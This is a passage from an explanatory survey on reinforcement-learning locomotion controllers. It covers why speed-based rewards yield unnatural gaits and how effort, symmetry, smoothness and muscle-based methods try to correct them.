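# Unnatural gaits in reinforcement learning and the motion priors that correct them

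## What a reward for moving forward leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts toward actions that scored well. Since about 2015, researchers have used it with neural networks as controllers to make simulated people and animals walk and run. Many of these bodies get where they should go but move unnaturally, with flailing arms, trembling joints, or longer steps on one leg than the other. The score mostly measures forward speed and includes little about how the body should move. Researchers disagree about where the missing information should come from. Some add terms to the score, and some build a more realistic body. Others use recordings of real movement, either as clips to copy or to train a motion prior, which is a learned measure of how closely a movement resembles the recordings.

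### A body, a policy and a score

A simulated humanoid consists of rigid parts linked by joints. Many times a second, a physics program computes how the parts move under gravity, contact with the ground and the torques (turning forces) of motors at the joints. Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a standard test body from an open-source library, has a torso, two legs with thigh, shin and foot, and two arms with an upper and a lower part. It has 17 motors: three at the waist, four in each leg, three in each arm and none at the ankles.

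Researchers call the learned controller a policy. Every 0.015 seconds of simulated time, this humanoid's policy takes in 348 numbers describing the body's positions, speeds, masses and forces, and outputs 17 torques, one for each motor. Each step yields a reward, a single number made up of a fixed amount for staying up plus an amount proportional to forward speed, minus penalties for large motor commands and hard contacts. An attempt, or episode, lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds, and ends early if the torso sinks below one meter.

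The goal of training is to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) got their best results on a walking biped with γ between 0.99 and 0.995. Their simulation ran at 100 steps a second, so a reward one second away counted 37% to 61% as much as an immediate one.

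The policy starts with random settings, and the body collapses almost at once. Training then repeats one cycle many times. The current policy runs for thousands of steps, choosing torques with some randomness. The algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return it had predicted from that position, then adjusts the network to make actions that did better than predicted more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for this work, keeps each adjustment small so that the new policy stays close to the old one. The policy is given no examples of walking, so only the reward or the physics of the body can favor a stride over a stagger.

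### The recurring faults

*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a system for copying recorded motion, attributes needless upper-body movement, peculiar gaits and unrealistic posture to objectives such as forward progress or holding a set speed. Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018), the same researchers' account for a wider audience, gives a similar description and adds jittering.

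Yu, Turk and Liu (2018), in *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, noted that the trained bodies look far more energetic than animals do, and that a body with perfectly matched left and right sides often learns a visibly lopsided gait. A symmetric body does not by itself rule out a limp. If the body and the reward are both mirror-symmetric, every limp on the left leg has a mirror image on the right that earns exactly the same return, and which of the two emerges is a matter of chance.

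The faults have persisted through several generations of hardware and software. In *Predictive Style Matching*, Nedelchev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) trained the Unitree G1 humanoid robot and reported that task rewards alone still tend to produce "stiff, asymmetric gaits". Their robot tracked its speed commands well and recovered from pushes. They argued that rewards for speed and balance rarely specify how the torso, arms and pelvis should work together in ordinary walking.

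Strange gaits are common but not inevitable. Schulman and colleagues described the result on their biped, which had only 10 driven joints, as a "fast, smooth, and stable gait". *A Walk in the Park* (2022), which trained a real four-legged robot in 20 minutes, reports naturalistic gaits from a reward with two terms, one for forward speed and one against turning. It attributes them to the choice of what the policy senses and controls. Both descriptions are the researchers' impressions, unsupported by measurement. Still, they suggest that a body with few spare joints has fewer ways to move strangely.

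### What "natural" can mean

A natural gait is close to how people or animals move. Closeness can be judged in at least three ways: by comparison with recorded motion, by biomechanical measurement, or by asking people who watch. Each fault also has its own measure. Jitter is usually measured by joint jerk, the third derivative of a joint's angle over time, which describes how abruptly the joint's acceleration changes. *ROOT* (2026) averages jerk over all joints, in radians per second cubed, and scores the feet separately by how steeply the force on them rises and falls. The foot score depends on the force sensor's scaling and sampling rate, so it can be used to compare only controllers measured in the same way.

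Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits*, measure lopsidedness by adding up the left-right differences in each joint's furthest bend and furthest extension, then dividing by the size of the same movements in people. Zero means that both sides reach the same extremes. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) compares the whole left and right curves over a stride, not just the extremes. It also measures how well the stride repeats and how closely the hip, knee and ankle follow human curves.

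A gait can pass one test of naturalness and fail another. Feng and colleagues applied their measures to a G1 running its manufacturer's own controller, at 28 speeds from 0.5 to 1.85 meters per second, and compared the results with data from 22 adults. The robot appears to walk much like a person, and its hip and knee angles follow the human pattern, with correlations typically above 0.8. But at 0.5 meters per second, the index of left-right difference in joint work was 3.37 for the robot and 0.31 for people, although the index based on joint extremes was almost the same for both (0.83 and 0.81). The robot also pushed itself forward with its knees, whereas people use their ankles. The comparison is imperfect because the people walked on a treadmill and the robot on a floor. The manufacturer had also trained the controller partly by imitation, so these results do not show the effect of a reward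 for progress alone.

Human judgment is the most direct test of naturalness. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) showed 46 students pairs of ten-second clips. Each pair compared a humanoid trained on the task reward alone with one whose low-level controller had first learned to follow human recordings. No response rated the task-only humanoid more natural, and 4% rated the two equal. *Towards Motion Turing Test* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 people to rate 1,000 movements by 11 humanoid models and 10 human performers. All the movements were first converted to the same neutral digital body so that raters could not tell robots from people by surface appearance.

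Measurements of a movement can disagree with how people judge it. *PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic scores on computer-generated movements that viewers had already sorted into better and worse. On the larger of two datasets, scores based on the average distance from a reference pose agreed with the viewers in only 57% to 63% of cases, where chance would give 50%. A score trained on human judgments reached 85%. Some of the movements that viewers liked could not be carried out in a physics simulator, and the body fell over. This problem matters less for reinforcement learning than the weakness of pose distance as a substitute for human judgment, since a policy that trains inside a simulator can only produce movements the simulator allows.

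Symmetry is also an uncertain sign of a natural gait. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a four-legged robot was rewarded for reaching a place rather than holding a constant speed, and it learned an asymmetric three-phase gait. The researchers thought this looked more natural than the gait of a robot rewarded for tracking a speed. They explained that animals do not usually keep their trunk at a constant speed, because doing so takes extra effort.

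### DeepMind's humanoid of 2017

The best-known demonstration of both the promise and the faults came from the company DeepMind. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, set out to see how far a simple reward could go. They trained three bodies: a two-legged walker confined to a plane, a quadruped, and a humanoid with 28 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), of which motors drove 21. The humanoid's reward at each step was

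r = min(vₓ, 4) − 0.005(vₓ² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

The first term rewards forward speed up to a cutoff, usually 4 meters per second. The next two are small penalties for overall speed and for straying sideways from the center of the track. The fourth is the effort penalty, in which ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared motor torques. The last term is a bonus for each step without a fall. Schulman and colleagues had used a similar bonus two years earlier, explaining that with penalties alone, a policy might do best by ending the episode as quickly as possible. A progress-only reward, like this one, consists mainly of forward speed, with at most small terms for staying upright and for effort, and no terms for arm movement, rhythm or smoothness.

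Heess and colleagues hoped that a reward for moving forward could still produce good gaits, because they suspected that odd gaits are a kind of overfitting, meaning a solution that happens to work in one narrow setting. On flat ground, staggering may get as much reward as striding, but hurdles, gaps and walls should make staggering fail more often, which widens the difference in return. The team therefore generated a new obstacle course for every episode and did not change the reward.

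The bodies learned to jump, crouch and turn with no reward for any of these. The planar walker's skills emerged reliably across random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's starting weights and chance events), and the quadruped's emerged with small variations. In some tests, walkers and quadrupeds trained on hurdles also handled changes in friction, slope and motor strength better than those trained on flat ground.

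The humanoid's results were less consistent. Under identical settings its gaits differed widely from seed to seed, and many were, in the researchers' words, "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". They wrote that its many joints make it prone to "exploit redundancies in the task specification" or to get stuck before reaching a better solution. They still obtained several good-looking runners for each terrain. They claimed that a varied environment was likely to improve the quality and robustness of what the body learns, but not that it would be sufficient. Their evidence is stronger for robustness, which they tested on two of the bodies by altering the ground and the motors, than for quality, which they judged by eye.

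### Quiet arms and windmilling arms

To illustrate such a redundancy, suppose that a humanoid earns v + 1 − cΣu² at each step, where v is its forward speed in meters per second, 1 is the bonus for staying up, Σu² is the sum of the squared torques of all its motors, and c is 0.001. The reward has the same form as those above, but the numbers are invented.

| Gait | Speed v | Torque sum Σu² | Reward per step |
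|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet arms | 5.0 | 200 | 5.80 |
| Windmilling arms, same speed | 5.0 | 250 | 5.75 |
| Windmilling arms, slightly faster | 5.1 | 250 | 5.85 |

From the first row to the second, windmilling the arms raises the torque sum by a quarter but lowers the reward by only 0.05, less than 1%. In the third row, the flailing also adds 0.1 meters per second, perhaps because it steadies the trunk, and the reward is then higher than for running with quiet arms. Flailing breaks even when it adds 0.05 meters per second, or 1% of the running speed. An onlooker would notice the arms before anything else but could hardly see so small a change in speed.

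The numbers are similar for the standard humanoid. According to Gymnasium's documentation, its reward is 5 for staying up, plus 1.25 times its speed, minus 0.1 times the sum of the squared motor commands, leaving aside the term for contact forces. No command can exceed 0.4, so running all six arm motors at full power lowers the reward by 6 × 0.4² × 0.1 = 0.096 per step. At 5 meters per second the first two terms total 11.25, so this penalty is under 1% of that, and a speed gain of 0.08 meters per second offsets it.

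Raising the penalty would discourage windmilling, but it would also penalize the torques that hold the body up and drive the legs. In the example, doubling c to 0.002 makes quiet arms and the faster windmilling score 5.60 each, and any higher value puts quiet arms ahead. Yu and colleagues observed that researchers usually keep the penalty low for fear of spoiling the main task, such as learning to balance, and that it therefore has a "negligible effect" on wasteful movement.

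A reward like this is an underdetermined objective. Many behaviors satisfy it about equally well, but the designer intended only some of them.

### Three candidate causes

When training produces a strange gait, the cause may be something the reward leaves out, something it encourages, or the training process itself. In principle, comparing the gait's return with that of a natural gait for the same body can distinguish these causes.

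If two gaits earn about the same reward, the reward does not determine which one the policy learns. This seems to be the case in the G1 experiments of Nedelchev and colleagues. Their task-only policy followed speed commands about as accurately as a policy that also learned from human walking data, but its upper-body motion was much further from recorded human motion, at a distance of 2.41 against 0.31. They computed the distance after aligning the two movements in time, so that a slightly late step did not count as an error. The task reward penalized foot slip, abrupt commands and hard impacts, but it did not determine how the arms should move.

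If a strange gait earns a higher return, better training will only produce it more reliably. In *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers*, a humanoid trained only on the task learned to roll up a staircase and earned a higher return than the one that walked. In early trials for *A Walk in the Park*, the reward measured speed in the direction the robot faced, so once the robot tipped over and faced the floor, diving onto its head counted as fast forward motion. The researchers fixed this by counting only the part of the speed parallel to the ground. A crude simulation can have a similar effect by rewarding movements that a real body could not perform.

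If the strange gait earns less reward than a natural one, training got stuck. Training changes the policy in small steps, so it can stop at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the reward even though a very different policy would earn more. A body that has learned to limp quickly may be stuck this way, because lengthening its short step a little makes it stumble, and it would have to pass through too many of these worse gaits to reach an even stride.

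An indifferent reward and a stuck search can be hard to tell apart. In the first two rows of the table, quiet arms earn more, so a perfect search would find them. Real training estimates the direction of improvement from noisy samples, and a difference of less than 1% can be lost in the noise. Heess and colleagues saw signs of both causes in their humanoids. Some of the variation between seeds came with slower learning and lower final returns, which suggested a local optimum to them. The rest did not, and they interpreted it as alternative solutions to the same task.

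## The view that the reward lacks terms for effort, symmetry and smoothness

Animals spend little energy, use their left and right limbs alike, and avoid abrupt changes of movement. On this view, gaits look unnatural because the reward omits these principles, and adding terms for them should produce natural gaits without recordings. Yu and colleagues hypothesized that natural locomotion would emerge from "simple and well-known principles in biomechanics", with no motion examples and nothing specific to one kind of body. Researchers call such training reference-free because it uses no recorded or hand-animated motion.

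### The price of effort

In the example of the runner with quiet or windmilling arms, each step earned v + 1 − cΣu², and a penalty weight of c = 0.001 was too low to outweigh the gain from windmilling. The table below raises c and adds two behaviors, again with invented numbers. Standing still has a torque sum of 20, and a beginner's stagger at 0.5 meters per second has a torque sum of 250.

| Penalty weight c | Standing still | Beginner's stagger | Quiet running | Faster windmilling |
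|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 1.25 | 5.80 | 5.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | −1.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 0.03 | 0.40 | −6.00 | 0.00 | −1.40 |

At c = 0.03 the quiet runner earns 0 and standing still earns 0.4, so the best policy is not to move. A weight of 0.01 looks about right for shaping the finished gait, since quiet running then earns more than both windmilling and standing, but it can still keep the policy from learning any gait. Training starts with a body that can barely stagger. At that weight a stagger earns −1.00 and standing still earns 0.80, so the reward favors standing still before the policy has learned to run.

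In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 centimeters tall, under nine weights for the energy penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1. The low weights saved no energy, and the high ones made the robot so unstable that it fell often. No weight in between gave a satisfactory balance between energy use and stability.

### Assistance that fades

Yu and colleagues found an early way around the problem in 2018. They kept the penalty high but made the task easier early in training by applying virtual, spring-like forces to the pelvis. One force pulls the body back toward the middle of its path, and the other pushes it forward toward the target speed. The policy still has to keep the body from pitching forward or backward, and it can learn to do so with little effort. Both forces then shrink to zero, so that by the end the body moves without help.

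Deciding how fast to withdraw the assistance is difficult. One schedule depends on the policy's performance. Whenever the policy regains 80% of its original return, the program looks for the largest cut in assistance that would still leave it 60% of that return. The other schedule reduces assistance to zero along a fixed path. The program moves to the next stage once the policy keeps the body up for at least six seconds and earns more than 70% of the return it had with full assistance. Without the return requirement, a policy that only stood still could pass. The fixed path needed about half as much data as the first schedule.

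The researchers also tried helping the body by placing a wall on each side of it and moving the walls apart as training went on. This did not work, because the body learned to lean on a wall, leaned further as the gap widened, and eventually fell.

### A loss for symmetry

Effort alone does not settle whether a gait is even, so Yu and colleagues added a term for symmetry. Clinicians measure gait symmetry over a full stride, but a reward based on that measure would arrive late, and an untrained policy has no regular stride to measure. The researchers therefore compared the policy's actions in mirrored situations. If the body is in some pose and the policy bends the left knee, then in the mirror image of that pose it should bend the right knee by the same amount. The mirror-symmetry loss adds up the departures from this rule:

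L_sym(θ) = Σᵢ ‖π_θ(sᵢ) − Ψₐ(π_θ(Ψₒ(sᵢ)))‖²

Here θ is the adjustable settings of the network, and π_θ(sᵢ) is the average action the policy takes in state sᵢ. Ψₒ mirrors a state and Ψₐ mirrors an action. The sum runs over the 20,000 simulated steps collected in each round of training. The program minimizes L_PPO + 4L_sym, where L_PPO is the ordinary PPO loss and 4 is the weight on the symmetry loss.

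The term L_sym belongs in the loss and not in the reward because it depends directly on θ. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO calculate how a change in θ makes each sequence of movements more or less likely, and they assume that the return of a given sequence stays the same. If L_sym were part of the reward, the same movements would have a different return after every update. In the loss, the term has its own gradient, which the program can calculate separately.

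A policy with symmetric actions can still produce asymmetric postures. When a humanoid carried 10 kilograms in its right hand, it moved more vigorously on the left to compensate. The loss also cannot strictly exclude a limp, because a policy that obeys the mirror rule perfectly could still limp on the left from one starting pose and on the right from the mirrored pose. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) criticizes such penalties on other grounds, saying that they enforce symmetry only loosely and may hinder training. It builds the mirror rule into the network instead.

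### Four bodies, one reward

Yu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated bodies, with these target speeds in meters per second:

- a simplified biped without arms, at 1 and 5;
- a quadruped, at 2 and 7;
- a six-legged creature, at 2 and 4;
- a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom, at 1.5, 5 and, backward, 1.5.

The biped walked at the lower speed and ran at the higher one, with both feet off the ground between steps, though the reward had no term for either gait. The quadruped trotted at 2 meters per second and either trotted or galloped at 7, depending on the random seed. The humanoid mostly let its arms hang when walking and swung them when running, which countered the turning motion of its legs.

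The researchers then removed one component at a time from the biped and humanoid experiments. Without assistance, the policy typically stood still or slowly fell over, as expected from the dilemma. Without the symmetry loss, training took longer and usually ended in a lopsided gait. The next table gives the average size of the motor commands and a symmetry index, which is twice the difference between the average torques of the two legs, divided by their sum. An index of zero means both legs produce the same average torque.

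| Task | Effort, full method | Effort, no symmetry loss | Index, full method | Index, no symmetry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped walking | 2.01 | 2.98 | 0.015 | 0.113 |
| Biped running | 5.57 | 6.05 | 0.003 | 0.498 |
| Humanoid walking | 6.20 | 7.84 | 0.008 | 0.069 |
| Humanoid running | 17.10 | 18.56 | 0.014 | 0.039 |

Symmetry also reduced effort in all four tasks. In another test, the researchers cut the biped's effort weight from 0.4 to 0.1 and trained it without assistance or the symmetry loss. It walked jerkily but didn't fall, and its effort was 5.96, about three times that of the full method. Its symmetry index was 0.042, better than the 0.113 of the assisted walker trained without the symmetry loss. The index compares only average torques, so a gait that looks plainly wrong can still score well. Neither measure compares the gaits with those of people or animals, and the claim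 that they look natural rests on the videos.

### A limit in place of a price

Huang and colleagues dealt with the same dilemma on BRUCE by limiting effort instead of penalizing all of it. At a speed of 0.1 meters per second, the motors may use 60 joules in a 24-second attempt, an average of 2.5 watts. A second limit caps the difference between mirrored actions, using the measure of Yu and colleagues. The program gives each limit a penalty weight that starts at zero, so effort is not penalized early in training. Each weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy meets it.

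The resulting policy used about 2.3 times less energy than the PPO baseline. The researchers also saw straighter knees, lighter steps and less body shaking. A limit in joules is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.015, but someone still has to choose it. Huang and colleagues needed a different limit for each speed, and each search for a suitable value took about four hours. When they tried adding more limits, training had trouble converging. They locked the robot's arms in place, so the experiment cannot show whether an energy limit would reduce arm flailing.

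### Energy and the gaits of a four-legged robot

The strongest evidence that effort alone can select a gait comes from four-legged robots. Horses change from walking to trotting to galloping as they speed up, and biologists have long explained the changes by energy: each gait is the cheapest within its own range of speeds. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, asked whether a robot that minimizes energy would find the same gaits unprompted. They trained a 12-kilogram Unitree A1 in simulation with the reward

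r = −20|vₓ − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04P + 20v*

where v* is the target speed, vₓ and v_y are the forward and sideways speeds, and ω is the rate of turning. P is the mechanical power of the 12 motors, each motor's torque times its joint's speed. The last term is the bonus for staying up.

The bonus helps to explain why this penalty did not stop the robot permanently. A robot that stands still loses 20v* for missing the target speed and gains 20v* from the bonus. Its joints do not move, so it uses no mechanical power, and its total reward is 0. A robot moving at the target speed earns 20v* − 0.04P, which is better than standing still unless it uses a great deal of power. In training, the robot first learned to stand still and only later began to move.

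Fu and colleagues trained one policy for each of three speeds with the same weights. A different gait appeared each time:

| Target speed (m/s) | Gait | Energy per meter | Energy per meter, conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The conventional controller plans each step with a physics model and follows a preset footfall pattern. It does not optimize for energy use, so it is a weak baseline, and the advantage over it nearly vanished at the highest speed. All three gaits carried over to the real robot with the same order of footfalls.

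The researchers also compared the robot with animals using the Froude number, the squared speed divided by gravity times hip height, which accounts for differences in body size. The robot's values were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, and sheep change gait at very similar values of 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Froude number depends only on speed and hip height, and the researchers chose the speeds. They did not choose the gait that emerged at each speed. The robot's walk and trot match the sheep's well, but its bounce is a looser match for the gallop because all four feet land at about the same time, while a galloping sheep lands them in sequence.

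When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, all the policies tapped the ground at high frequency, a motion that could burn out real motors. But the energy term was not enough on its own. The original training ground was slightly uneven, and when they made it flat, all ten attempts ended in tilted, unstable gaits. This partly supports what Heess and colleagues had hoped for from varied terrain, though here the uneven ground was combined with a strong energy term. A single policy for all speeds learned only to walk and trot when trained directly, so the researchers had to start it off by having it copy the three separate policies.

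### Arms that swing with and without a reward for it

Arms are a harder test than legs, because a body can walk well with its arms in almost any position. In *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained a controller for the humanoid robot Digit. Their reward had no term for arm swing and they used no recorded motion, but the robot still swung each arm forward with the opposite leg, as people do. Biomechanists have proposed that arm swing takes little effort and saves more elsewhere, and the researchers suggested that the energy terms in their reward might have led the robot to swing its arms.

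They did not test the suggestion by removing those terms. Their ablations covered the network and the training procedure. They also described the reward as "tuned through trial and error", so the arm swing may partly result from choices they made while watching the robot walk. Some asymmetry remained, and the robot stepped sideways better to the left than to the right. The humanoid of Yu and colleagues, also trained to save effort, hardly swung its arms at walking speed, so minimizing effort evidently does not produce the same arm motion on every body and under every reward.

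In 2025, two groups rewarded the mechanical function of arm swing instead of relying on it to emerge on its own. When a person walks, the legs twist the body back and forth about its vertical axis, and the arms cancel much of the twist. *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the arms and legs as separate learners and adds a reward based on the whole body's angular momentum, which measures this twist. The robot swung its arms naturally and recovered better from pushes, both in simulation and on hardware.

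Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025), in *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, used a similar term for the Unitree G1:

R = −L² − 0.4(L_left − L_right)²

L is the angular momentum of the whole body about the vertical axis, and L_left and L_right are the contributions of the two arms. The first part penalizes a nonzero L. The second favors equal contributions from the arms, which occur when one arm swings forward as the other swings back, because both then add angular momentum in the same direction.

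The same reward contains terms for a straight knee, switched on only for walking, and for a strong push-off and short ground contact, switched on only for running. In simulation, a single policy stood, walked and ran, and the momentum of the arms largely canceled that of the legs. On the real robot, the researchers showed standing and walking but not running. The terms come from studies of human walking, but they are much more specific than a few general principles, because a designer who rewards straight knees has already decided what the gait should look like.

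### Smoothness

A common remedy for trembling joints is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the action differs much from the previous one. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this is needlessly indirect, because the reward affects the policy only through a learned and often inaccurate estimate of future returns, while smoothness depends only on the policy's outputs. They therefore added two penalties to the policy's objective, much as Yu and colleagues had done with symmetry. One is the distance between the actions for two successive states, ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖. The other is the distance between the actions for a state and for a slightly altered copy of it, ‖π(s) − π(s̄)‖, so that a little sensor noise does not change the action much.

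Trembling can arise even in a toy problem where the policy has to close a gap to a target and the ideal action equals the size of the gap. The trained policies instead behaved almost like a switch, pushing hard one way and then the other, and oscillated around the target. With the penalties, the actions came close to the ideal.

The penalties made control smoother in every combination of four standard tasks and four training algorithms, but by varying amounts. For a four-legged body trained with PPO, the score for rapid fluctuations fell from 6.09 to 1.60, and the return rose from 3,735 to 4,257. With another algorithm, the score on the same body hardly changed. Returns fell somewhat on a pendulum task, where the smoother policies took longer to reach the goal. On a real drone, the method cut power use by almost 80% compared with an earlier controller that relied on an elaborate reward.

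A smoothness penalty raises the same dilemma as an effort penalty, because an untrained policy needs abrupt movements to find out what works. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, increased the penalty linearly from zero to its full weight over training. They kept only the penalty on changes between successive actions. They compared seven methods on ten combinations of task and algorithm. Their method gave the smoothest control in nine, and its average return was higher than without any penalty in all ten, though sometimes only slightly. On a two-legged walker trained with PPO, the fluctuation score fell from 1.68 to 0.41 while the return rose from 3,510 to 4,071.

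These are good results for trembling, but smoothness is only a small part of looking natural. An arm that swings in circles at a steady speed is smooth, and so is a steady limp, but neither looks natural.

### Twenty-eight weights

Rewards for full-sized humanoids combine all these terms with many others. Long, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with Perceptive Internal Model*, trained two robots, the Unitree H1 and the Fourier GR-1, to climb stairs and cross gaps without recorded motion. Their full reward has 28 terms. Positive weights reward and negative weights penalize:

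| Purpose | Terms and weights |
|---|---|
| Following commands | walking speed 1.0; turning speed 1.0 |
| Steady trunk | vertical speed −0.5; roll and pitch speed −0.025; tilt −1.25; body height 0.1 |
| Effort | joint power −0.000025; torque −0.0000025; joint speed −0.0001 |
| Smoothness | joint acceleration −0.00000025; change of action −0.01; change of that change −0.01 |
| Posture | error from target joint angles −0.25; deviation from the default pose: arms −0.1, hips −0.5, waist −0.25 |
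| Hardware limits | joint angle −2.0; joint speed −0.1; torque −0.1 |
| Feet | stumbling −3.0; clearance −0.25; exactly one foot on the ground 0.25; sideways distance between the feet 2.5; slipping −0.25; sole flat to the ground −2.0; feet parallel −2.5; contact force −0.00025; contact momentum −0.00025 |

The sizes of the weights are not directly comparable, because a squared joint acceleration can be very large while a tilt is small. Still, the researchers had to choose each of the 28, and several concern looks as much as function. The arm term, for example, penalizes arms that leave their default pose. Training also uses a mirror-symmetry loss and a schedule that locks the arms and waist at first and gradually frees them. H1 climbed stairs 15 centimeters high, and the researchers call its gait natural, though they did not measure it against human walking.

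### Are the terms specific to the task?

One objection to a list like this is that it describes walking term by term instead of stating general principles. A term for keeping exactly one foot on the ground, for example, would be wrong for running and meaningless for crawling. Liu and Lau (2025), in *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion*, add that the behavior is highly sensitive to the choice and weighting of terms, and that even careful tuning can leave unnatural quirks. They drop most of the terms but still use no motion recordings. They first train a simple model with a central mass and two springy legs to walk, then give the humanoid a bonus for moving its center of mass and feet in a similar way. The bonus does not constrain the arms, because the model has none.

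Researchers who use recordings also complain about tuning. According to *T-GMP* (2026), a style reward learned from recorded motion makes training much less sensitive to the other weights, so the same weights work for many runs. The paper's reward still includes terms for smoothness and energy, so the recordings reduced the need for such terms but did not replace them.

Defenders of the reference-free approach reply that long lists of reward terms are customary but unnecessary. Fu and colleagues left out the usual penalties on torque, foot slip, joint speed and abrupt action, and found that all of these quantities fell anyway as the robot learned to save energy. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports training a full-body humanoid controller in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, with only essential reward terms and an automatic schedule for the penalty on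 abrupt actions. Defenders also point out that no recordings exist for an invented six-legged creature, and that a motion that suits a human or a dog may waste energy on a robot with other proportions.

The reply is convincing for steady walking and running. Yu and colleagues used the same terms for bodies with two, four and six legs, mainly changing the effort weight (0.15 to 0.4) and the bonus for staying up (4 to 11). It is less convincing for other movements, since low effort and symmetry do little to specify how to dance or throw a ball. *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies the approach to a new task, acknowledges that a reward without a reference can be underdetermined and that smooth motion that does not exploit simulator flaws is hard to achieve.

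Yu and colleagues conceded that their gaits fell short of animation based on recorded movement. They also noticed that the style of a gait depended heavily on the range of torque each joint could produce, which they had set by judging how strong each joint ought to be. When they greatly increased the strength of the humanoid's legs, it hopped. Some of the information that made their gaits look natural therefore came from the body rather than the reward.

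## The view that a realistic body makes a simple reward enough

Some researchers think the missing information should come mainly from the body. People move as they do partly because of their muscles, tendons and reflexes. Most simulated humanoids have a motor at each joint that can produce its full torque in any position and at any speed, so they can move in ways that no person could, or that a person would find exhausting. On this view, a body with realistic limits would rule out most strange gaits or make them earn less reward, so a simple reward would be enough.

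### What a joint motor permits

*Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation* (Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues, 2019) computed the highest jump a simplified two-dimensional figure could make from a crouch. The figure's center of mass reached 1.27 meters with muscles and 1.6 meters with motors that could exert up to 200 newton-meters at each joint. People can produce 200 newton-meters, but not in every position. The motor-driven figure bent its knees and ankles extremely far to lengthen its push. In one such pose it used 163 newton-meters at the knee, while the nearest combination of torques that human muscles could produce included only 102 at the knee.

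The researchers then kept the motors but gave them the limits of muscles. For a million random combinations of joint angles, joint speeds and torques, they computed the closest torques that a detailed muscle model could produce. They trained a neural network on the results, and the simulator used it to replace every impossible torque with the nearest possible one. The jump fell to 1.26 meters. A second network estimated the least muscle effort that could produce a given torque, and this estimate served as a more realistic effort penalty.

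They trained a humanoid to walk and run with these networks and nearly the same reward that Yu and colleagues used. Under fixed torque limits, the walker twisted its body from side to side and moved its ankles unnaturally fast, and at the higher target speed it hopped instead of running. Under the muscle-like limits, it walked with torques a person could produce and ran at the higher speed. The realistic effort penalty also gave the walker longer, slower steps.

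Two results are evidence against the view that a realistic body alone determines how the humanoid moves. With a low weight on effort, the humanoid hopped even under the muscle-like limits, so the reward still had to favor walking. The arms, which had ordinary motors, also moved differently from one random seed to the next. Jiang and colleagues explained that light arms have little effect on the motion of the whole body.

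### Why muscles are hard to train

In a muscle-driven simulation, the policy sends each muscle an excitation between 0 and 1, which stands for the signal from the nerves. The muscle's activation follows with a short delay and produces a force of roughly

F = F₀(a · f_L · f_V + f_P)

F₀ is the muscle's maximum force and a is its activation. The factor f_L falls when the muscle is longer or shorter than its best length, and f_V falls when it shortens quickly. The term f_P is the passive resistance of a stretched muscle. Each muscle's force, multiplied by its leverage, adds to the torque at every joint the muscle crosses. Muscles can only pull, so every joint needs muscles on opposite sides.

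Having so many muscles hampers trial and error. *DEP-RL* (Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues, 2022) showed why independent random changes to the muscles cancel out. Suppose that n small actuators replace one motor, each with 1/n of its strength, and that each receives independent noise. If the noise gives the single motor's force a variance of σ², it gives the combined force a variance of only σ²/n. With 600 actuators, about as many as the muscles in a human body, the typical random push is about 4% as large as with one motor. The limbs barely move, so the policy learns little about which movements would earn reward.

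Variations that affect related muscles together do not cancel in this way. The researchers produced them with differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), a rule that turns changes in muscle length into muscle commands. When one muscle's length tends to change shortly after another's, the rule strengthens the connection between them, and within seconds the limbs make large, coordinated movements. During training, DEP briefly takes over from the policy at random moments. After training, the policy runs alone.

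The researchers tested DEP on a two-dimensional runner with 18 muscles, rewarding only speed. With DEP, all five training runs produced an even, alternating gait, compared with one in five without it. But they wrote that the movements did not yet match human motor control and that further work should add incentives for natural motion. A realistic body did not prevent unintended solutions either. In a task meant to produce hopping by rewarding a high center of mass, one of the five policies lifted a leg above its shoulders instead.

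### Walking with penalties for effort and pain

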